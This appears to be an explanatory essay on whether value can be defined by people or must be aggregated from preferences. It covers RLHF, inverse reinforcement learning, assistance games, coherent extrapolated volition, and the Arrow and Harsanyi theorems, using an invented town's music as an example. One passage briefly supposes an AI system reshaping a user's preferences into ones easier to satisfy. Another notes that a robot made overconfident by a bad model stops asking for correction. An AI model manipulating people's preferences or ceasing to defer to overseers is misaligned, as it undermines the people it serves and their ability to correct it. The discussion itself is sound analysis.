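# Can people define what is valuable, or must value be derived from aggregated preferences?

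## The question and the positions on it

Value theory is the philosophical study of which things are good and what makes them good. One long dispute within it is whether people can define what is valuable or whether value must be derived from their combined preferences. Many philosophers and economists hold that something is good for people to the extent that it satisfies their preferences, so finding out what is valuable to a community means collecting and combining its members' preferences. Others think that some value exists only through the practices of particular groups, or cannot be added up, so people have to recognise and describe a new kind of valuable thing before any measurement can include it. The dispute matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers must give a system an objective, and they usually build it from records of what people prefer.

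An invented case helps distinguish the views. In a town of a thousand people, fifty have developed a new form of music. They play in pairs, with one player breaking off a phrase and the other completing it. A completion is good if it surprises a listener who knows the form but still sounds right afterwards. The fifty often argue about who does this well. The other 950 residents have never heard the music and have no opinion of it.

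A preference count can give different answers about the value of the same music, because the result depends on the question asked and on how the counter treats the 950. If the town asks only whether the playing should go on, and the counter treats silence as indifference, the music wins by 50 to 0. If the town asks instead who should have the hall on Thursdays, and 300 residents mildly prefer a film night, the music loses by 300 to 50. But if the counter decides that each player cares ten times as much as each film-goer, the music wins by 500 to 300.

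Measuring engagement by the hours residents spend listening gives a definite figure. If the fifty spend four hours a week on their music and all thousand residents spend five hours with the radio, their music accounts for 200 of the 5,200 hours, a little under 4%. That share might well rise if the players replaced broken phrases with a catchy refrain, but by their own standard they would then be playing worse.

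The fifty themselves would talk about particular performances, saying that Tuesday's duet was good because of how the second player shaped the phrase, or that last week's was dull. They would give reasons that a newcomer can learn and dispute. But those reasons don't show how the music compares with a film night, and the players have an interest in a favourable verdict.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes this as a subjective comparative evaluation. People state preferences in votes and surveys, and observers infer them from choices. A ranking alone gives very little information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same ordering can stand for a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered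 judgement that it is better.

Lacking a preference is also different from being indifferent. An indifferent resident has compared the music with the film night and rates them equally, while a resident who has never heard the music has a gap in her ranking. Listening for an evening might reveal a preference she would have reached on reflection anyway, or leave her free to settle the matter either way. She might also find the two so unlike that she can't rank them. Recording all 950 residents as indifferent hides these possibilities.

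A utility function assigns a number to each option so that higher numbers match preferred options. If A ≻ B means that a person prefers A to B, then

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B).$$

The numbers show only the order of preferences. If a resident ranks film above music above football, 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. Decision theorists give the distances between the numbers a meaning by asking about gambles. If she is indifferent between music for certain and a coin toss between film and football, music lies halfway between them on her scale. Her scale still has no natural zero or unit, and it does not show how strongly she feels compared with her neighbour. The ten-to-one weighting in the dispute over the hall required that comparison, so whoever counted the preferences had to get it from another source.

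Aggregation means combining many people's preferences or utilities into one ranking or score. One method is majority voting. Another is to convert everything to a single unit, such as money, and add it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists treating opposed preferences as cancelling out, weighing them by intuition, and talking until some people change their minds. This last method hardly treats preferences as fixed inputs.

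A metric is a quantity that someone sets a system to raise, usually in place of something harder to measure, such as listening hours in place of the worth of the music. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that one problem with such substitutes is that preferences combine values with other signals. A resident may attend Thursday concerts because the playing is good, because her brother plays, or because the hall is warm, and the attendance figure is the same in each case. The paper proposes instead a thick model of value, a structured representation that keeps why people value something and the practice in which they value it.

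A kind of good is a category, such as the novel or friendship, with its own standard of what a good instance is. In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Raz (2001) describes judgement by kinds as having two steps. A critic first classifies a building as a Byzantine or Gothic church, then judges it by the standard for churches of that kind. Features that would spoil a Gothic church may be merits in a Byzantine one, so the critic can call both buildings good without contradicting herself. The town's music is a new kind of good in this sense if it has its own standard and that standard picks out something worth having.

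Group-specific value is value that exists, or that people can recognise, only through the practices or standards of a particular group. These two conditions are very different, since a value might exist independently of the group even if only its members can recognise it.

AI researchers have mostly worked with thinner terms such as preferences. Tan and colleagues use the term "preferentist approach" for representing human values as preferences and building AI objectives from them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group whose values a system should follow. The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern. The sample somewhat favours these results because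 the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which concern training on human preferences or feedback. Pairs of raters also agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, with a kappa (a score that discounts chance agreement) of only 0.22.

### Three meanings of "people define value"

People may create a value by deciding on it. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because people think they do. Raz contrasts this convention with the beauty of lilies, which nobody explains by saying that other people value them. If the fifty players agree that the oldest of them opens each evening, their agreement makes that the right way to begin.

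A value may exist only because a practice sustains it. There was no opera before people composed, staged and attended operas, and it is hard to see how excellence in opera could have existed earlier. Yet a critic who calls an opera good points to how the music enriches the words, not to attendance. The practice explains how the standard could come to exist, but arguments about music explain why it is a standard of excellence, and participants can get those arguments wrong.

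People may instead only have to recognise and describe a value that does not depend on them. Raz allows that a sunset is beautiful whatever anybody does, although people need concepts and sensitivities acquired from a culture to appreciate it. If the town's music is like the sunset, the fifty are the first people able to recognise its value.

What a machine could do by itself depends on which of these meanings applies. If a decision creates the value, no analysis can replace the decision. If a practice sustains the value, a machine would have to wait for the practice to form, but might then study it and judge some performances better than some participants do. If people only recognise the value, a good enough nonhuman observer could in principle recognise it instead. So showing that people are needed to describe a new value today does not show that the value comes from them.

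### Five positions

The simplest position is that people's actual preferences are what counts. Its attraction is that nobody has to judge what other people want. On this view, how much the music matters depends on how much the fifty want it, and on whatever anyone else comes to want. If they all lost interest tomorrow, the town would have no reason to keep it going. Few philosophers defend the view in this plain form. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that a person can get what she wants and be worse off for it. The view is also primarily an account of well-being, or what is good for a person. It covers all value only if one adds welfarism, the claim that well-being is the only value there is.

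Many preference theorists therefore count corrected or informed preferences, those that people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. This helps with the 950 residents, since we can ask what they would prefer after learning to hear the music. But John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass shows a limit. The man may know every relevant fact, make no logical mistake and still want to count grass, and it is far from obvious that counting makes his life go better. The town raises a second difficulty, because learning to hear the music means learning the fifty's standard, and the correction seems to assume that this standard is worth learning. A defender can reply that the lessons only cause new preferences, and that the preferences alone determine what is valuable. She then needs to explain why these lessons count as information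 when a clever advertising campaign for the same music would not.

Raz holds that many values depend on shared practice and that people can still be mistaken about them. Some values exist only if there is, or once was, a sustaining practice, by which he means shared conduct guided by a belief that it is worthwhile. The practice is necessary but not sufficient, and the number of people who take part in it or ignore it doesn't determine whether its object is valuable. Fifty people can sustain a kind of music that is worthless, and an outsider may argue that they have. If the music is good, it is good without restriction, even for a town that ignores it.

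A fourth position holds that groups or individuals make things valuable by committing to them. An old version for groups is a reading of Protagoras that goes back to Plato, on which anything a city decides is just is therefore just in that city. For individuals, Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that life satisfaction theories of well-being are a form of desire theory concerned with a person's life overall, and that only these theories let individuals decide what makes their lives go well for them. A more modest version, which Tan and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, counts acts of will, such as resolving on a particular career, among a person's reasons. Commitment in this sense differs from preference, since a player may prefer to stay at home on a wet Thursday and still have reason to turn up because she has made the music part of her life. The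 difficulty is that her resolution may give her a reason without giving the other 950 any.

Finally, value may be independent of both preference and practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* asks the reader to imagine a world that contains only a Vermeer painting, and to grant that the painting has aesthetic value there. That world would then contain value that is not good *for* anyone. The example illustrates the position more than it supports it, because the reader has to grant the disputed point at the start. In the town example, the position implies that the fifty discovered something that was good before they played it. Raz accepts that value is independent in the case of sunsets and simple sensory pleasures, but he finds this strained for art. He asks whether Joseph Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered an excellence that nobody had noticed before.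 Someone who thinks composers explore a space of possible music could answer that he did.

### Two claims that can come apart

Critics of preference-based objectives often make two claims together, though either could be true without the other. The first is that some value cannot be aggregated, either because two values are incommensurable (they lack a common scale) or because, as Charles Taylor argues about cultures, the good is more than a sum of benefits to individuals. The second is that optimisation, a search for whatever scores highest on an objective fixed beforehand, cannot find new kinds of value.

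Suppose the value of the music and the value of a clinic share no common scale, so no total can include both. A program searching for sound patterns that hold a listener's attention might still produce the first broken phrase, and fifty people might take it up, develop a standard and arrive at the form described. Optimisation would then have led to a new kind of good whose value nobody can aggregate with that of other goods.

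Now suppose that everything can be valued exactly on one scale, so residents who know the music can add its value to that of films and football. A planner who optimised the town's evenings a year before the fifty began would still have left out the music, because it was not yet an option and nobody had a preference about it. Aggregation works perfectly in this town once someone has added the new option.

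In the second claim, "find" can mean producing an instance of a new kind of good or recognising it as one. The attention-seeking program produces an instance but does not recognise it, because its score does not distinguish a fine completion from a merely catchy one. It is often plainly true that a given objective will miss a new kind of good, but a single missed case cannot establish the much stronger claim that every possible objective will miss it.

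Theorems about combining preferences and philosophical arguments about common scales bear on aggregation, and experiments show whether people in fact trade one good against another. Simulations and the record of deployed systems bear on what optimisation finds or misses. Public trials test whether people can describe a value well enough for a system to use it. Whether a value depends on people to exist remains mostly a philosophical question, because the same history of fifty players and a new form is consistent with people creating the value or discovering it.

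## How AI objectives are built from preferences

The case for building AI objectives from preferences starts with the worry that engineers who choose a system's objectives themselves will put their own idea of a good life into a product that strangers will use. If the engineers instead find out what those people want, they don't have to decide whether, for example, local music is better than a film night.

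The economist John Harsanyi held that in judging what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", and called this the principle of preference autonomy. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, quotes the principle in order to reject it, but it is appealing because it protects a resident who would rather play music haltingly than take up something her neighbours consider sensible. It is also stronger than the observation that people usually know what suits them, which would still let an expert overrule someone whenever the expert knew better.

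Preferences also have a practical advantage because they can be recorded. Engineers can collect thousands of choices and rankings, train a system on some of them and test it on the rest, but nobody has a comparable dataset of what is truly worthwhile.

Engineers still influence an AI system's objectives when they build them from people's preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that someone has to choose whose behaviour the system learns from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. The chosen group can be narrow. Smart and colleagues quote researchers who trained GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to continue text), acknowledging that they fitted it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

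### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of the approach bases an AI's objective on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes this objective for a "Friendly" AI, one that acts in humanity's interests.

The proposal depends on the difference between a decision and a volition. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is would work out that Fred would choose box B if he knew too, and give him that box.

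An AI following the proposal would predict what people would want if they were better informed, quicker thinkers and "more the people we wished we were". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, it would do this for humanity as a whole and keep the desires that converge. Suppose all thousand residents of the town would come to love the music once they had learned to hear it. Their wishes converge, so the AI would protect the music even though 950 of them have never heard it. If half would love it and half would still rather watch films, their wishes don't converge, and the AI gets no clear instruction about the music.

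The phrase "the people we wished we were" means that the standard of improvement comes from the people themselves and not from the programmer. Yudkowsky also meant the procedure only as a starting point. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, he wrote that extrapolated humanity might choose to change the process, or to write code other than a Friendly AI.

A programmer implementing coherent extrapolated volition would still have to decide what counts as knowing more and how much agreement counts as convergence. Different choices could give different answers, and the extrapolated people could correct a bad choice only if the first run represented them well enough to let them. Coherent extrapolated volition remains a proposal, and nobody knows how to reliably predict even one person's idealised wishes.

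### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Less ambitious methods infer people's preferences from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, which engineers normally supply. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers instead supply examples of behaviour, and the program searches for a reward that would explain them. For example, it might infer a reward from recordings of an expert moving a robotic arm, then use that reward to learn the task itself.

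The inference needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. A common one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person chooses option $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility she can expect from it. $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the option with the highest expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks that option.

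Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem Gabriel discusses as "degeneracy". A reward that is identical for every outcome fits any behaviour, since no action could have done better. A program could also infer from a player's faithful attendance that she hates the music and reliably chooses what she likes least. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such hypotheses. So engineers have to assume something about human rationality before they can learn anything about what people want.

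Assistance games, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues developed, use the same kind of inference but keep the machine uncertain. A person and a machine act together, and both do well to the extent that the person's preferences come true, but only the person has direct knowledge of those preferences. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives three principles for such a machine:

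1. Its only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. It is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He argues that designers can't simply write down the right values, because people can't necessarily articulate them. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), he contrasts his design with the standard one, in which engineers give a machine an objective and count it as intelligent if it achieves that objective. A machine built that way can fully achieve its objective even if nobody wanted the result.

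Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a robot can book the hall for a resident's concert. The booking is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants it. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first, the interruption subtracts 1, but it books only if she says yes, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and the robot asks. If its estimate were 99%, booking at once would be worth 9.8 and asking only 8.9, so it would book without asking.

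The robot therefore defers to her only while it is uncertain. That is reasonable if it becomes confident in its estimate for good reasons. But if it becomes confident because the engineers modelled her badly, it will stop asking her when it most needs her correction.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly rely on comparisons. A language model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

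The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the picks. It is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose $A$ has a reward of 2.0 and $B$ has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.223, so the predicted probability that the rater picks $A$ is 1/1.223, or about 82%. During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the rater's actual pick. The penalty is about 0.20 if she picked $A$ and about 1.70 if she picked $B$. With the larger penalty, the program adjusts its numbers more to make that pick more probable.

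The 82% depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same figure. It also doesn't show how much better $A$ is. It could describe one person who wavers, or a group of 100 in which 82 people slightly prefer $A$ and 18 strongly dislike it. Combining the preferences of people who disagree raises further problems.

Tan and colleagues note that raters are typically asked something like how well an answer follows the instructions. A rater is then judging whether the answer is good of its kind, much as Raz's critic judges a Gothic church, and she may not want to read either answer herself. Tan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, as developers use it, teaches a system a standard such as helpfulness, and that the raters' picks are evidence about that standard. If so, the people who write the raters' instructions make an important decision about value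 before anyone collects a preference.

### What researchers use

Of the methods above, only training on comparisons is widely used for language models. Smart and colleagues (2026) describe developers using RLHF to steer models towards qualities such as helpfulness, safety and fairness. They also discuss direct preference optimisation, which uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers increasingly use other language models to make the comparisons, because human raters are slow and expensive. Inverse reinforcement learning is used more narrowly to learn tasks from demonstrations, particularly in robotics, while assistance games are mainly a research framework.

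The review by Smart and colleagues gives some idea of how thoroughly preferences dominate the research. They started with four papers, each cited more than 1,000 times, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the reviewers read each paper and answered the same set of questions about it.

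The reviewers found that 79% of papers did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximisation, and 90% treated values as measurable. The choice of seed papers probably inflates the 87% figure especially, since RLHF works by maximising a learned reward, and the reviewers call that result unsurprising.

Some of the other findings are much less reliable. The reviewers classed 66% of papers as having a "thin" conception of value and 3% as having a "thick" one, meaning one that places a value in its social context. But pairs of raters agreed on that question only 52.8% of the time, and on whether a paper assumed one basic value or several only 54.0% of the time. The review reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70%. The sample stops in 2024, so it can't show whether researchers have since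 changed their habits.

### Four theses and a proposed replacement

Tan and colleagues break the preferentist approach into four theses and say that most alignment work assumes at least two of them. They present their objections as a research agenda and do not claim to settle any single point.

The descriptive thesis is that people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function. Tan and colleagues reply that people depart from this systematically, for instance when rewording the options changes their choice. They add that ordinary reward functions can't represent some common aims. A reward function scores each moment and adds up the scores, but whether a person is keeping a promise depends on what she said last month. The scores will miss this unless engineers include that history in their description of the present. A utility function over whole histories can include the promise, but then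 so many functions fit her behaviour that it is hard to choose among them.

One proposal is to model decisions in stages instead. A person first judges the options under separate concepts, such as beauty or honesty. She then weighs those judgements against each other, though she may be unable to if the values are incommensurable, and finally chooses. On this view, her preferences result from her values, so an engineer who records only the preferences lacks the reasons that would help predict her view of something new.

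The thesis about rationality is that people and machines ought to maximise expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A standard defence is that a trader could exploit anyone who doesn't. Suppose someone prefers a good concert seat to a bad one but can't rank a film ticket against either. She might swap the good seat for the film ticket, then that ticket for the bad seat. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a seat she likes less than the one she started with.

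Tan and colleagues answer that she can avoid the loss by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the bad seat and keep the film ticket. If this is right, a gap in someone's ranking isn't irrational, and a machine doesn't need to fill it in for them. Tan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory covers how people should pursue their ends but not which ends are worth having.

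On the preferentist view, an AI system serving one person should do whatever best satisfies her preferences. The objection is that she has no single, fixed set of preferences. They change as she learns or takes up a new way of life, and people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. A system that tries to satisfy her current preferences as fully as possible might also change them, perhaps to ones that are easier to satisfy.

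According to the thesis, a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence that they would enjoy it but not that the chatbot ought to do it. Similarly, if most raters overlook some form of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's choices will overlook it too. Tan and colleagues also argue that developers have commercial and political reasons not to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, even if someone worked out how.

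Their alternative is to fit each system to standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes not assuming it knows what its user wants, informing her about a hard choice without making it for her, and refusing to harm other people. The assistant still has to learn her preferences, but the standard governs how it acts on them. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards. Where no negotiation has taken place, designers might use the standards those people would have agreed to.

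Negotiating standards works best for familiar roles, since most people know roughly what a good driver does. A general AI assistant has no history of shared expectations, and people will bring their preferences to any negotiation about it. Designers who rely on hypothetical agreement must also predict what people would accept, which brings back some of the difficulties of extrapolated volition. Negotiation does let people explain why a standard is bad and persuade others, which raters can't do when they only choose between two answers.

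Tan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

### Preferences about culture, and corrected preferences

A defender of preferences can reply that much of this criticism assumes too narrow an idea of what people want. Tan and colleagues themselves observe that alignment researchers often work with self-regarding preferences, which concern a person's own life. But preferences can be about anything. A resident who will never attend a duet may want the town to keep its music, and may want the hall shared fairly even if she loses her film night.

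*Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* develops a version of this reply. It defends an "autonomy principle", on which each informed person decides which of her concerns receive the weight she is due in moral decisions. She must understand how her weight will combine with other people's, but she need not give it to her own well-being. A player could give all of hers to the survival of the music. So a preference count need not leave out culture or fairness.

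The wider count also includes unwelcome preferences. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others behave in private, and that some preferences are malicious. If 200 residents want the fifty players silenced because they dislike them, that wish now counts. Counting a wish for fairness alongside a wish for films is also odd. A resident who wants the hall shared fairly thinks fairness is important, and she would no longer want the town to act on her idea of it if she found that idea was mistaken. Her preference expresses a judgement that could be wrong, and counting the preference doesn't check the judgement.

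The usual remedy is to count only corrected preferences, which philosophers sometimes call "laundered". Gabriel objects that this requires a "corrective lens", so the method no longer relies only on observed preferences. Critics go further, saying that the correction brings in outside values, which would remove the main reason for using preferences. Whether they are right depends on what in the preferences needs correcting.

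Some mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a resident plans to go to Thursday's concert only because she thinks her brother is playing, and he isn't. Telling her the truth changes her plan but not her underlying aim, just as knowing about the diamond would change Fred's choice of box.

A harder case is a player who took up the music as a boy because he wrongly believed it would please his father, and who forty years later loves it for itself. A rule that discarded every preference with a mistaken origin would exclude much of what people care about. To keep this one, the rule would need some view of when origins matter, which we can't get from the facts about his childhood.

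Malicious preferences are even harder to deal with. Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, but a spiteful resident may be as well informed and logical as Rawls's man who counts blades of grass. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. Someone who excludes the spiteful wish is therefore making a moral judgement about it rather than correcting a mistake.

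The best way to defend correcting people's preferences is to take the standard for correction from the people themselves, as Yudkowsky's proposal tries to do. Many spiteful people wish they were kinder, so discounting their spite gives them what they want on reflection. This doesn't help with someone who is content to hate his neighbours. And if a person's wishes about herself conflict, as when she wants to know the truth but also wants to keep a belief that the truth would destroy, somebody must decide which wish takes priority.

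The critics are mostly wrong about corrections to means but largely right about corrections to ends. A defender of the preference-based approach can accept this by adding a few rules that don't come from preferences, such as a rule against counting malice, and letting preferences decide everything else. This imposes far less on people than a full list of approved goods, but it gives up the claim that preferences alone determine what an AI should pursue.

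### Adding up views and agreeing on principles

Gabriel thinks designers should not search for the correct moral theory, because even a true theory would not persuade everyone. They need a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree. He says they can either aggregate individual views into a verdict or look for principles that people with different views would each accept, possibly for different reasons.

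If the town votes on who gets the hall on Thursdays, film night wins by 300 to 50. The residents might instead agree that any group that can fill ten chairs gets one evening a week. Film-goers might accept this because it ends the quarrel, the players because they need a room, and others because they may want to start a club later. The rule settles how the town treats the music without anyone having to rate it.

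Gabriel suggests several sources of such principles. One is existing agreement, particularly about human rights, which people from different traditions support for different reasons. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks people choosing rules for AI this way would probably insist on safety and might require the technology to benefit the worst-off. People can also choose principles through voting and public discussion, so the two approaches overlap in practice.

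People agree most easily on vague principles. Gabriel reports a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what those principles meant and how to apply them. The residents could have the same trouble with their rule about the hall, because the fifty players perform in pairs and someone will soon ask whether they are one group or several.

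## What theorems say about combining preferences

A town that agrees on a fair rule for sharing its hall doesn't have to rank music, films and football, but an engineer training a reward model does have to rank answers, because the model gives each one a score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, shows which rankings are possible and the trade-offs of each way of producing one.

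### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose 900 residents have now heard the music and fall into three equal groups:

- 300 rank music above film above football.
- 300 rank film above football above music.
- 300 rank football above music above film.

Music beats film by 600 to 300, because everyone except the film-lovers prefers it. Film beats football by the same margin, and so does football against music. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

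A circle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the council first votes between music and film, and then between the winner and football, football gets the hall. If it starts with film and football, and then votes between the winner and music, music gets the hall, even though everyone's preferences are the same.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore asked whether any method at all could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting some modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

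- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

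Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining preferences meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates only the social ordering condition, as the example of the 900 residents shows. Any replacement that always produces a ranking must violate at least one of the other four.

Arrow's theorem is about what a method can guarantee for every possible set of rankings. Many methods work well for the rankings that a particular town has. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and did not think of them as obvious truths. People who reject one of them can avoid the result.

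### Ways out

One way to avoid the problem is to give up unrestricted domain, because some sets of preferences never come up. Suppose residents are choosing whether the hall should close at nine, ten or eleven. Each has a favourite time and likes the others less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are listed from earliest to latest.

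Closing times can be ordered along a line, unlike music, films and football. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern, but people can't count on that when they choose a method in advance.

Slightly relaxing the requirement of a consistent social ordering doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if collective indifference may be intransitive but collective strict preference may not, any method that meets the other conditions gives every member of some group a veto.

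A more popular escape is to drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With four options, first place earns four points and last place earns one. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and B gets 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so B wins. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

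The extra information can be useful, because a resident who ranks film first and music tenth has told us more than one who ranks them first and second. But the example also shows how a voter can gain by lying. When critics raised this with Jean-Charles de Borda, he reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people.

People could also grade the options as good, acceptable or poor, and the town could rank options by their median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If one resident's "acceptable" is another's "good", an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

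The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Arrow excluded them because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring strength of preference on each person's own scale isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. The method also has to compare different people's scales. The ten-to-one weighting in the dispute over the hall was one such comparison.

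### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy came up earlier, reached a much better result for aggregation in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem covers prospects, which are options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory.
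2. The collective ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the collective ranking treats them as equal. This is a Pareto condition.

The collective ranking must then match a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the utility of option $x$ on person $i$'s scale, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition allows negative weights. Later versions rule them out by adding that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

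*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the addition comes from. The argument works for two residents, Ann and Bob. Ann cares only about getting a music lesson, and Bob cares only about getting a film ticket. We can compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, both get their prizes on heads and neither does on tails. In the split toss, Ann gets her lesson on heads and Bob gets his ticket on tails.

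Ann has a 50% chance of a lesson either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a ticket either way. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good. If the collective value of neither getting anything is 0, expected utility theory gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Ann only}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Bob only}).$$

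Doubling each side shows that the value of both prizes is the sum of their separate values.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider Harsanyi's theorem one of the most important contributions to ethics in the last century. Earlier utilitarians assumed that overall good is a sum. Harsanyi derived this from premises that don't mention addition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

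Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's for two reasons. It uses people's attitudes to gambles, which Arrow left out. It also considers only one set of individual rankings, so it needs no condition on how the collective ranking should respond if people's rankings change. Mongin (1994) later proved a version that covers many sets of rankings.

The theorem shows that some weights exist, but not what they should be. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (2012) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as "weighted utilitarian" rules. A collective ranking that counts each film-goer ten times as much as each player can meet all three premises. Counting everyone equally requires a further principle, such as that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. That principle assumes we can compare different people's levels of well-being. Harsanyi argued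 that a rational and impartial person must act as if she could make these comparisons, much as someone betting on a horse must act as if she had a probability in mind.

The Pareto condition also assumes that a change is good or bad only if it makes a difference to someone, by their own lights. Harsanyi meant his approach to exclude "impersonal cultural values" and any interests a state has apart from those of its members. If the town's music disappeared and this made no difference to anyone, the condition would imply that the loss was neither good nor bad. A person who thinks the loss would still be bad rejects the condition, and Harsanyi's proof gives her no reason to accept it.

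### Objections from Sen, Weymark and Diamond

Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that even if Harsanyi's theorem is sound, it doesn't establish utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, but the numbers in the theorem come from choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life is going.

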